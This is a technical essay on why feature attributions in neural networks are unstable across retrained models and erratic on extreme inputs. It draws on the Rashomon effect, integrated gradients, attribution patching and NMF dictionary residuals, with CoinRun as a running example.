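When a coin and a long wall always appear together, training determines only the sum of their weights. If that sum is two points, one network could add 2 for the coin and nothing for the wall, and another could do the reverse, so which of the two matters more can change when the network is retrained.

The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of good but different models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) defines the Rashomon set as all models in a given class whose average loss on the data is at most a chosen threshold. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) points out that other definitions use the loss on unseen data.

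*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) defines a related Rashomon property. A class of models has this property if, for any two features in the same correlated group, one model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. The paper shows that this follows from symmetry. Suppose swapping the coin and the wall leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and some model relies more on the coin. Swapping the model's two inputs then produces a second model with the same expected loss and the opposite ranking.

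Exact symmetry is rare in real data, but near-optimal models can still disagree widely about feature importance. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the importance ranking from the single best decision tree with the ranking from 10,000 near-optimal trees. It uses Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of features and −1 when they disagree on every pair. τ was −0.22 on the "bank" dataset and 0.71 on a diabetes dataset. With the best 100 trees instead of one, τ rose to 0.64 and 0.89.

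### The impossibility theorem

Write φⱼ(f) for the importance of feature j in model f. Importance is never negative. A typical measure is the absolute Shapley value averaged over many inputs. The theorem concerns three properties of a ranking:

- Faithful: whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f), the ranking for model f puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
- Total: for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other.

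Caraker and colleagues prove that if a class of models has the Rashomon property, no ranking is faithful, stable and total. They call the third property completeness, but it is unrelated to attributions summing to the change in output.

The proof takes two features j and k from one correlated group, a model f with φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f), and a model f′ with φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′). Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and total. Because it is total, it puts one feature above the other. If it puts j above k, stability requires the same order for f′, but faithfulness to f′ requires k above j. If it puts k above j, the same contradiction arises with f. So no ranking can have all three properties.

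Under this strict definition of faithfulness, the proof doesn't need totality, because faithfulness to f requires ranking j above k and faithfulness to f′ requires the opposite. The proof needs all three properties under a weaker definition, in which a faithful ranking must never reverse a model's order but may report a tie. A stable ranking can then avoid the contradiction by tying j and k, and only totality rules out that tie.

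Caraker and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property. The theorem is therefore secure, but it does not show how often retraining reverses a ranking or how far apart the importances are.

### What the theorem leaves to further assumptions

Caraker and colleagues estimated the size of the problem by making assumptions about particular kinds of model. Their main case is gradient boosting, which fits each new decision tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. When two features are correlated, the one the first tree uses gains an advantage in later trees.

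Let T be the number of trees and r the correlation. The researchers assume that the feature chosen first gets T/(2 − r²) splits and that each of the other features in its group gets (1 − r²)T/(2 − r²). They also assume that importance is proportional to the number of splits, so the first feature is 1/(1 − r²) times as important as each of the others. This ratio grows without limit as r approaches 1.

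Lean can check this deduction but not whether the assumptions describe real models. The researchers tested the ratio with XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, on synthetic data with ten features in two correlated groups. The table compares the formula's prediction with the measured ratio of splits for trees of different depths, over 30 random seeds.

| Correlation r | Formula | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
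|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

At high correlations, the formula's predictions are far too high. For trees of depth 1, replacing r² with 0.6r² brings them close to the measurements, because a single split captures only part of a feature's signal. Caraker and colleagues describe their formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

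The mechanism itself has better support. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads used groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, importance became steadily more concentrated within each group. This did not happen when they averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees.

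### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They examined pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. A pair's flip rate was the share of models that disagreed with the majority about which feature mattered more, so it could not exceed 50%. They counted a dataset as unstable if any such pair had a flip rate above 10%. By this measure, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 12 of the 34 with fewer than 20 features and 40 of the 43 with 20 or more.

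The researchers consider 68% a lower bound, because a pair whose true rate is near 10% often goes undetected with 20 models. But the count can also be too high, because a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had 30 such pairs that varied independently, the chance of at least one crossing it would be about 90%. The figure for datasets with many features may be high partly because they have more pairs.

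Caraker and colleagues also trained 50 XGBoost models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Worst perimeter and worst area, which have a correlation of 0.98 and are about equally important, had a flip rate of 48%. The flip rate was only 2% for mean area and mean concave points, which have a correlation of 0.82 but differ in importance. In a set of 32,581 loans, borrowers' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their ranking was stable because age mattered about three times as much. Correlation therefore makes a ranking unstable only when the features also have similar importance.

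Of the 435 pairs in the breast cancer data, 162 (37%) had flip rates above 10%. Some of this instability came about because each model had a different split between training and test data. When all the models shared one split, the number fell to 102 (23%).

Twenty small neural networks trained on the breast cancer data were less stable than the XGBoost models. The flip rate was above 10% for 380 feature pairs (87%), and it was 40% for worst perimeter and worst area. To check how much of this came from the random sampling used to estimate the Shapley values, the researchers repeated the estimate 20 times for a single network. Only 47 pairs (11%) then had flip rates above 10%, and worst perimeter and worst area never changed places. Most of the instability therefore came from differences between networks.

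Collinearity cannot explain all of the instability, however. By the researchers' grouping, about 301 of the 435 pairs consist of features in the same correlated group. Even if all of those pairs were unstable, at least 79 other unstable pairs would consist of features that do not share a group.

### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models independently and averaging each feature's importance across them. Their full method, DASH, also varies the training settings and selects models that rely on different features. In their study of first-mover bias, they measured how well rankings agreed between repeated runs, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the breast cancer data, agreement was 0.38 for the usual procedure of choosing the single best model, 0.86 for plain averaging over seeds and 0.93 for DASH. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9,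 it was about 0.98 for both plain averaging and DASH, compared with 0.96 for the single best model.

The benefit for individual pairs is less clear. *The Attribution Impossibility* claims in its summary that averaging 25 or more models brings the flip rate below 1%. But it also reports flip rates that average 3–4% on synthetic data and, in the breast cancer data, reach 29.8% for worst perimeter and worst area and a maximum of 48% for any pair. The graph accompanying the 1% claim shows the relative variation of the averaged importances, not the flip rate.

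The statistics of averaging explain most of the discrepancy. Let Δ and σ be the mean and standard deviation, across models, of the difference in importance between two features. If this difference is normally distributed, averaging the importances over M models ranks the two features in the wrong order with probability Φ(−√M · Δ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

| Gap Δ/σ | 1 model | 25 models | 100 models |
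|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.15 | 44% | 23% | 7% |
| 0 (either order) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Averaging 25 models therefore brings the error below 1% only when the gap is at least about half of σ. Worst perimeter and worst area have an estimated gap of 0.15σ, so reducing their error to 5% would take about 120 models. Their measured flip rate fell to zero with 50 models because there were only 50 in total, so every average contained the same ones.

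When two features are equally important, training more models doesn't help rank them, and the analyst has to report a tie. Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting one when the average difference between the two is less than 1.96 standard errors. A tied pair has no order to reverse, so the flip rate among the remaining pairs can be low even if some pairs would flip nearly 50% of the time when forced into an order. In their synthetic tests, a method that left pairs unranked when their confidence intervals overlapped had flip rates of 0.2–3.1%, but it ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs.

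Averages can also suggest an order that is not in the data. Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on a function that treats two correlated features, x₁ and x₂, identically. For an input where both features had the same value, the average attributions were 3.90 for x₁ and 4.65 for x₂. Four of the networks ranked x₂ higher, but the network with the second-lowest test error did not. Laberge and colleagues recommend reporting only the statements on which all good models (the Rashomon set) agree. Here, that means reporting that x₁ and x₂ both rank above the other two features, without ranking them against each other. Their method doesn't yet cover the full Rashomon set of a neural network, so an analyst has to rely on a sample of trained networks, which may miss some disagreements.

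### Can retraining reverse a sign?

The theorem does not directly cover the buzzsaw in CoinRun, because it concerns non-negative importances, usually summarised over many inputs. The buzzsaw's attributions could be positive or negative and came from a single frame. Caraker and colleagues argue that attributions for single inputs are, on average, at least as unstable as summarised ones. Single-input attributions vary more between models, but the gap between two features' attributions can also be larger for one input than on average, so the features do not necessarily change order more often.

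A similar argument applies to signs. Suppose one network gives the coin a weight of +3 and the wall −1, and an equally good network gives them −1 and +3. When both activations are 1, the coin's attribution is +3 in the first network and −1 in the second. Any account that gives the coin the same sign in both networks is wrong about one of them. This argument is an inference from the idea behind the published theorem, not part of the theorem itself. However, *dash-impossibility-lean*, Caraker's description of the accompanying code, also states that signs cannot be both faithful and stable.

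However, signs should be more stable than rankings. Swapping weights of +1.5 and +0.5 reverses the ranking but leaves both signs positive. A swap reverses the signs only if one of the weights was negative, which can happen under collinearity but doesn't always.

Averaging importances would also hide a disagreement about sign. For the two networks above, the coin's absolute attributions average 2, while its signed attributions average 1. Hidden-layer attributions are also hard to compare, because a given channel in one trained network may not detect the same thing as the corresponding channel in another. Hilton and colleagues analysed attributions in detail for only one of the agents they trained, so we don't know whether a retrained agent would also give a buzzsaw both positive and negative attributions.

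### When the average answers the wrong question

An attribution that would change after retraining can still be correct about the network in use. If a bank's model uses income and ignores the ratio of debt to income, an explanation that attributes the output entirely to income is right, even if an equally accurate model uses the ratio and ignores income. Caraker and colleagues accept this, and for debugging a deployed model they recommend reporting its own attributions with a warning about instability.

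Averaged attributions are more useful for learning about the data, such as which measurements carry information about a disease. They can mislead about why a particular model made a decision. In a simulation of loan applications with five correlated income features, Caraker and colleagues found that 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants would get a different main reason for their rejection depending on which of 25 models the lender used. They recommend basing the stated reason on the average. But if the deployed model ignores the debt ratio, an applicant who reduced it because of the averaged explanation would still be rejected.

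The same problem affects audits for discrimination. Caraker and colleagues compare an audit of a single model to a coin flip, because a retrained model might rely on postcode where the first relied on income. This variation matters for claims about the training procedure. But an auditor who wants to know whether the deployed model relies on postcode should examine that model, since averaging its attributions with those of retrained models could hide that reliance.

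A bank could avoid the conflict by deploying the average of its models' outputs. As Laberge and colleagues note, Shapley values are linear in the model, so the averaged model's attributions are the averages of the individual models' attributions. If one model has weights of 2 and 0 and another has 0 and 2, the averaged model has weights of 1 and 1, so equal credit is correct for it. Averaging the attributions gives the correct result only if they keep their signs, which the importances in DASH do not.

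## Why do attributions become erratic when a network's output is extreme?

Attributions from the same network can be clear on one input and confusing on the next. In the CoinRun frame where the crouching agent set off the buzzsaw detector, most features had substantial positive and negative attribution. *Understanding RL Vision* tentatively suggests interactions between features as the cause. This is plausible, but opposing contributions, steep gradients where the output is flat, and coarse integration could produce a similar pattern.

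### Large attributions that cancel

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not their individual sizes. If F = 100x₁ − 98x₂, with a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 1), the attributions are +100 and −98. They sum to 2, but their absolute values sum to 198, 99 times the net change. Both attributions are correct, since setting x₁ to zero would lower the output by 100. But a 3% error in either one would be larger than the whole change in the output.

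Cancellation alone doesn't explain why one frame looked so different from the rest, because with CoinRun's zero baseline the attributions can sum to a small number on ordinary frames too.

Stronger activations do not explain the erratic attributions either. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) studies ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, and the gradient is constant along the straight path from zero to the input, so integrated gradients equal gradient times input. L2 pooling scales the same way. If CoinRun's later layers had no biases, doubling every activation in layer 2b would therefore double every attribution and their sum, and the ratio of the absolute total to the net change would stay the same.

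CoinRun's later layers must have biases, since their output is nonzero when the activations are zero. The gradient can change along the path only because of these biases, which determine when each later unit switches on or off.

### Steep gradients where the output is flat

The output's rate of change along the path is a sum over features, so it can be close to zero while the individual slopes are large. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues found this in an image classifier (*Guided Integrated Gradients*, 2021). On the path from a black image to a photograph, the output barely changed over the last 70% of the way, but the gradient stayed large.

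Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points on the path were correlated. Random variations would mostly average out over the path, but correlated ones can add up, so pixels unrelated to the predicted class could accumulate attribution. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proposes giving less weight to gradients near the baseline, but its analysis treats the fluctuations as uncorrelated noise. If they are correlated, averaging will remove less of the noise than this analysis predicts.

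Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much the flat part of the path contributes to attributions. They split each path at the point where the output had made 90% of its total change, then computed attributions for the two parts separately. Attributions sum to the change in output (completeness), so those from the later part sum to only 10% of the total change. The table gives averages for three image classifiers. The size ratio is the norm of the later attributions (the square root of the sum of their squares) divided by that of the earlier ones. Faithfulness compares the effect of removing the highest-ranked pixels with that of removing the lowest-ranked, so higher is better.

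| Network | Position of the split (0 to 1) | Size ratio, later to earlier | Faithfulness, earlier part | Faithfulness, later part | Faithfulness, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.128 |

Attributions from the later part of the path were larger in all three networks, although they accounted for little of the change in output. They were also less faithful, and the earlier part alone gave better rankings than the whole path. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output along the path before interpreting an attribution. Nobody appears to have published such a plot for CoinRun, so it is unclear whether the value function levels off in the same way.

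Kapishnikov and colleagues' remedy, Guided Integrated Gradients, changes the path to try to avoid regions where irrelevant pixels have steep slopes. At each step, it considers the pixels that have not yet reached their final values and moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute slopes. But this can't remove every large cancellation. For 100x₁ − 98x₂, the slopes are the same everywhere, so any path that raises both inputs by 1 gives attributions of +100 and −98.

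### How one unit can affect every feature's attribution

Interactions can explain why features unrelated to the false alarm would suddenly gain attribution. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes

h = max(12s + 4p − 6q − 5, 0)

where s, p and q are the activations of detectors for buzzsaws, platforms and walls, and the value falls by one point for each unit of h. On a frame with a platform and a wall but no buzzsaw, p and q are 1 and s is 0. The unit is off all along the path from zero, so none of the features gets any attribution through it.

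Now suppose a false alarm raises s to 1. The unit is active for the second half of the path, and its output becomes 5. The attributions are −6 for the buzzsaw, −2 for the platform and +3 for the wall. The platform and wall activations have not changed, but both now have nonzero attributions, with opposite signs. A unit whose weights for one feature differ between positions could likewise give that feature attributions of both signs.

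These attributions depend on the path. If p and q rise first, the unit is still off when s starts to rise, and the buzzsaw gets the whole −5. Similarly, for the product x₁x₂, the straight path splits the attribution evenly between the two features, but changing them one at a time gives all of it to the feature that changes last.

Kavak and Wachinger (2026) show in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that attributions depend on the path only because of interactions between features. If the output is a constant plus a separate function gᵢ(xᵢ) of each feature, the slope for feature i depends only on xᵢ, so the feature's attribution is gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(bᵢ) on every path, where b is the baseline. When features interact, changing the path can move attribution between them.

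Inputs can interact even when the gradient is constant along the straight path. For example, L2 pooling of two activations computes √(x² + y²), whose gradient is constant along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 4). The straight path gives x an attribution of 1.8 and y an attribution of 3.2, while changing x first and then y gives x 3 and y 2.

Interactions also make it misleading to add up the effects of changing features one at a time. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) gives the example of a product of three quantities that rises from 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 to 5 × 12 × 1.5 = 90. Resetting each quantity to its old value while keeping the other two at their new values lowers the product by 18, 82.5 and 30, respectively. These effects sum to 130.5, but the total change is only 86. Integrated gradients give about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which do sum to 86.

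Any method that satisfies completeness needs a rule for dividing the joint effect. *DeltaTrace* (2026) divides it for attention, the operation in which a language model takes a weighted sum of values from different positions. Suppose a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and its value from 2 to 5, so their product rises by 2.6. Changing the value alone contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and changing the weight alone contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The remaining 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 arises only because both changed. *DeltaTrace* splits it equally between the weight and the value, which gives the same result as averaging over the two possible orders of changing them.

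More elaborate paths have not reliably improved attributions. Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 methods on three sets of images and two networks. Some methods used generative models to create curved paths from noise to the image. Replacing one generator's curves with straight lines between the same endpoints improved results in 33 of 48 comparisons and worsened them in 3. For a second generator, the same change improved results in 10 and worsened them in 13. Guided Integrated Gradients beat standard integrated gradients when they removed the top-ranked pixels first, but did slightly worse when they restored those pixels first.

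The best overall method used straight paths and averaged the results over 16 random-noise baselines. It ranked first on seven of nine measures. Therefore, the choice of baseline mattered more than the shape of the path for these classifiers.

### Errors from too few integration steps

Integration error can exaggerate the effect of a unit that switches on late. Suppose the bias in the example above is −9.5 instead of −5. With all three activations at 1, the unit is active only for the last 5% of the path, and the correct attributions are −0.6, −0.2 and +0.3. Of the ten points that the CoinRun researchers used, only the last falls in the active stretch, but it is weighted as a tenth of the path. The computed attributions are therefore −1.2, −0.4 and +0.6, double the correct ones.

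This sum can also miss a unit completely, because all ten gradients will be zero if the unit is active only for the first 5% of the path. For a unit that switches on or off once, the error for each feature is at most a tenth of what its attribution would be if the unit were active along the whole path. But many units can switch on the same frame, and their errors can add up.

The completeness gap is a useful check, but it does not always reveal such errors. *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error in the summed integral. Errors in individual attributions can cancel in that sum. If the correct attributions are +100 and −98 and the computed ones are +105 and −103, the gap is zero although both are off by 5. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated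 Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) points out that the gap is only a lower bound on the total error.

Swain and Singhi measured the gap for Inception-v3 on about 40,000 images. The table gives this gap as a share of the total that completeness requires. For the second row, they used 200 images to find where the gradient usually changes fastest and placed more points there.

| Method | 16 points | 32 points | 64 points | 128 points |
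|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, evenly spaced points | 71% | 37% | 17% | 7% |
| Integrated gradients, optimised points | 40% | 22% | 12% | 7% |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 79% | 79% | 73% | 61% |

Even 128 evenly spaced points did not quite bring the average gap below the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. The gradient changed fastest about a tenth of the way along the path, where the darkened image became bright enough for the network to respond. Guided Integrated Gradients also had a large gap with 128 points, so some of the apparent effect of its path may be numerical error. These percentages may not apply to CoinRun, whose network is much smaller and whose path starts at a hidden layer.

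The number of steps needed can also differ between inputs. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 references and 2,048 for the other five in its final attributions. A step count that works on ordinary CoinRun frames could be too low for an unusual frame.

The usual solution is to add steps. In a test on synthetic data, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) found that the relative gap for its variant of the method roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled. Some networks can be integrated exactly. Feng and colleagues built graph networks from polynomials and needed only eight integration points for a network of four blocks, but their guarantee does not cover ReLU networks. Swain and Singhi mention an exact method for piecewise-linear networks, which requires about 14,000 gradients per image for large models. This method would not apply directly to the CoinRun network, because L2 pooling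 is not piecewise linear.

### Curvature and attribution patching

A single gradient is even less reliable than ten when an activation changes a lot. This matters in language model research, where researchers commonly use activation patching, replacing one internal activation with its value from a different input and measuring the change in the output. Each component needs its own run, so researchers often use attribution patching instead, which estimates all the effects from one gradient calculation.

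Let M(a) be the output as a function of the activation a, and let δ be the change in a. A Taylor expansion gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at a. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so its leading error is ½ δᵀHδ. Suppose M(a) = a² and the activation moves from 1 to −2. The slope is 2 and δ is −3, so the estimate is −6. The true change is 4 − 1 = +3, so even the sign is wrong. The second-order term is ½ × 2 × 9 = 9, and adding it gives the correct answer.

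Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use this term to flag unreliable estimates. Their reliability score is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|)

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. For the move from 1 to −2, R is 1.5. For a move from 1 to 0.7, R is only 0.15, and the estimate of −0.6 is close to the true change of −0.51. The score grows in proportion to δ, so a component that is easy to estimate on an ordinary input can be hard to estimate on an extreme one.

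Zhang and Wang tested the score on attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a small language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. But only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, so the score is better for choosing which components to check than which to reject.

They also tested the second-order correction, either in one step or in five smaller steps, recomputing the derivatives at each step. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

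| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too costly |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M because the activations changed so much that the higher-order terms mattered. Using five steps reduced the error in every case shown, but the error for facts stayed above 40%.

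The relevant curvature comes mostly from later layers. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature made them much worse.

The score and the correction both miss a ReLU that switches on between two activations, because both assume that the output is smooth. In the three-feature example, the unit is off when s = 0, so its slope and second derivatives are zero. The predicted effect of raising s to 1 is therefore zero, even with the correction, but the true effect is −5.

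Cancellation can also hide an important component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that a component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +100 and the indirect effect is −98, for a total of +2. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 2% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is only +0.04, one-fiftieth of the true value.

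Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. It greatly improved the ranking of three neurons that attribution patching had missed. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is strong evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation cannot explain why it was missed. Kramár and colleagues also found that attention weights near 0 or 1 caused many underestimates, because the gradient there is close to zero. Recomputing the exact attention weights fixed most of these.

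A few components often account for most of the error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports a GPT-2 example in which four components accounted for 80% of it. Many of the errors on a single prompt also had the same sign. The paper's method, Guided-AP, measures a small representative sample of components exactly and shifts the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimated effects.

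On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had 17–26% less error than a method using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The shift has to be calculated from a representative sample of components. Calculating it from the components with the largest estimates instead increased the error in eight of nine settings.

Errors also tend to recur across prompts, so Zhang and colleagues used earlier prompts to correct average effects on new ones. The correction cut the error by 75–79% for factual completion but raised it by 52% for one model on the name task.

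### Measurements that would separate the causes

The table lists measurements on the CoinRun frame that could distinguish between the possible causes, more than one of which may be present.

| Possible cause | Measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few integration steps | Use 1,000 steps instead of ten | Many of the opposite-sign attributions shrink or disappear |
| Steep gradients where the value is flat | Plot the value and each feature's accumulated attribution along the path | Attributions grow where the value barely changes |
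| Interactions | With fine steps, compare several paths between the same endpoints | Attributions differ greatly between paths |
| Opposing contributions without interactions | Compare the same paths, then remove each feature separately | Attributions are the same on every path and match the effects of removal |

Using the layer 2b activations from the preceding frame as the baseline would help to isolate the false alarm. The attributions would then sum to the change in value between the two frames, −9 percentage points, and any activation that had not changed would get zero on the straight path. In the three-feature example, this baseline attributes the whole −5 to the buzzsaw and nothing to the platform or wall. The result would be less clear in the game, because the scene moves between frames and many activations change slightly.

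Interactions fit the frame best of the possible causes, because they explain how a false alarm could give attribution to features that had little before. This is still a conjecture, because no one is known to have made any of these measurements on the frame. Hilton and colleagues published the network's weights, and the network is small enough to measure exactly the effect of removing each activation in layer 2b individually. The layer has a 32 × 32 grid and 32 channels, so this would take 32,768 runs of the later layers.

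## Why is part of an unusual input's attribution left unexplained?

Unusual CoinRun frames often had attribution with mixed signs and a large dictionary residual, which is the part of the attribution that the NMF directions cannot rebuild. Hilton and colleagues suggested that NMF weights every frame equally, so a few unusual frames have little influence on the directions. That can happen, but NMF usually minimizes squared error, which gives frames with large values more influence than frames with small ones. A frame outside the sample used to fit the directions has no influence on them.

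### Measuring the residual

Let a be the vector of attributions to a layer's channels at one position, and let â be its reconstruction from the dictionary. The residual at that position is r = a − â. A frame's residual share is the sum of the absolute residuals over all positions and channels, divided by the same sum for the attributions.

Suppose a layer has four channels, each frame has attribution at only one position, and the dictionary has a buzzsaw direction (1, 0, 0, 0) and a coin direction (0, 1, 0, 0). On an ordinary frame, the attributions are (−3, 4, 0.5, 0). The residual is (0, 0, 0.5, 0), and its share of the total absolute attribution is 0.5/7.5, or 7%. On an unusual frame, the attributions are (−3, 1, 6, −2), so the residual is (0, 0, 6, −2) and its share is 8/12, or 67%. The buzzsaw and coin attributions sum to −2 on this frame, but all four channels sum to +2. An analyst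 who ignored the residual would think the frame's features had lowered the output.

Squaring the entries before adding them gives shares of 1% and 80% for the same two frames. When the fit is optimal, the squared share is at most 100%, but the absolute share can be higher if a direction mixes channels. For example, the best reconstruction of (1, 0, 0, 0) from the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). This leaves a residual of (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), with an absolute share of 150% and a squared share of 75%.

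The way a method handles signs also affects the residual. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), work on activations with negative values has largely moved from NMF to semi-NMF, which allows negative entries in the directions but not in the amounts. Semi-NMF can reproduce the row (3, −1) exactly with one direction, while the CoinRun method, which splits rows by sign, needs two. But if a feature's attribution is positive on some frames and negative on others, semi-NMF needs two directions and the CoinRun method needs one.

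The CoinRun directions were nearly one-hot, so the residual is mostly attribution to channels that have no direction. The main illustration uses four directions, which leaves about 28 of the layer's 32 channels without one. If a false alarm switches on a later unit that also depends on those channels, attribution to them can rise suddenly. The interactions that might explain the mixed signs could therefore also explain the large residual.

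### How much influence does one frame have?

Suppose an analyst uses NMF to fit a dictionary to 2,000 frames, where each feature has its own channel and no two features appear at the same position. Leaving out a feature adds the sum of its squared attributions to the error, so NMF keeps the features with the largest sums.

The weakest feature that NMF keeps appears in 100 frames (5% of them), at one position and with size 1 each time, so it contributes 100 × 1² = 100 to the squared total. One frame also contains an unusual feature in a channel that is otherwise inactive. If the unusual feature has size 5, it contributes only 25 and stays in the residual. If it has size 12, it contributes 144, and NMF uses the direction for it instead of the weakest feature. The unusual feature then has no residual, but the weakest feature is left unexplained in 100 frames.

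The outlier takes over a direction when its size exceeds s√(pN), where N is the number of frames, p is the share of frames that contain the weakest retained feature, and s is that feature's size. With the 2,000 frames here, the threshold is 10. With 20,000 it would be about 32, so a single outlier has less influence in a larger sample. An unusual feature can be smaller if it appears in several frames. Five frames with the same feature at size 5 contribute 5 × 5² = 125, which exceeds the 10² = 100 needed to take over a direction among 2,000 frames.

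Huang, Nie and colleagues likewise warn in *Robust manifold nonnegative matrix factorization* that a few outliers can dominate NMF because it squares their errors. The explanation Hilton and colleagues suggested therefore works for moderate outliers but not for very large ones. To give frames equal influence, an analyst would have to scale them all to the same size first. The outlier of size 12 would then contribute at most as much as any other whole frame.

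### Outliers outside the fitting sample

The buzzsaw hallucination lasted for only one time step, and the researchers fitted the directions to a sparse sample of the agent's play. If an event occurs in one frame in 10,000, a random sample of 2,000 frames will miss it about 82% of the time. The hallucination frame may not have been in the sample, in which case its size and weight would not have affected the fit.

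An analyst can describe a new input by keeping the dictionary fixed and choosing the non-negative amounts of each direction that minimize the squared error. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses this procedure for image classifiers. It applies NMF to the activations of image crops and treats each direction as a concept. In one example, a classifier labelled a picture of a man on the moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow.

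The explanation is plausible, but concepts fitted to images that the classifier labels "shovel" are unlikely to include a spacesuit. Any activation specific to the spacesuit would be in the residual. ACE, an earlier method, went further and discarded some concepts that appeared in only one image of a class. Fel and colleagues consider this loss of information a possible concern.

### Robust factorization

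Robust NMF reduces the influence of outliers. Kong, Ding and Huang (2011), in *Robust nonnegative matrix factorization using L21-norm*, proposed a version that adds up the lengths of the residuals without squaring them. If rᵢ is the residual of row i, the two objectives are

Squared error: Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖²

L2,1 norm: Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖

In the example above, leaving out the ordinary feature still adds 100 to the error under the L2,1 norm, but leaving out the outlier of size 12 adds only 12. An outlier must now be larger than 100, rather than 10, to take over a direction. *Analysis of the robustness of NMF algorithms* (Díaz, Steele and Nguyen, 2021) describes a common way to compute the fit, which repeatedly weights each row's squared error by 1/‖rᵢ‖. The outlier's weight is 1/12, so its squared error of 144 contributes only 12.

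Jiang and Ding (2017) argue in *Outlier Regularization for Vector Data and L21 Norm Robustness* that the lack of squaring does not fully explain this robustness, because an outlier's error is still large. They show that the L2,1 fit is the limiting case of a procedure that pulls every outlier back to a fixed distance from its reconstruction. Moving an outlier further away then has no effect on the fit, although its residual keeps growing. In the example, this holds only up to an outlier size of 100, beyond which the outlier dominates the fit.

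*Truncated Cauchy Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) limits the penalty for any single error. For an error x, the penalty is ln(1 + (x/γ)²) up to a cutoff and constant beyond it. With γ = 1 and a cutoff of 5, the penalty for the outlier is at most 3.3, while the penalty for leaving out the ordinary feature is 69. The table shows which feature ends up in the residual.

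| Size of the outlier | Squared error | L2,1 norm | Truncated Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Outlier | Outlier | Outlier |
| 12 | Ordinary feature | Outlier | Outlier |
| 150 | Ordinary feature | Ordinary feature | Outlier |

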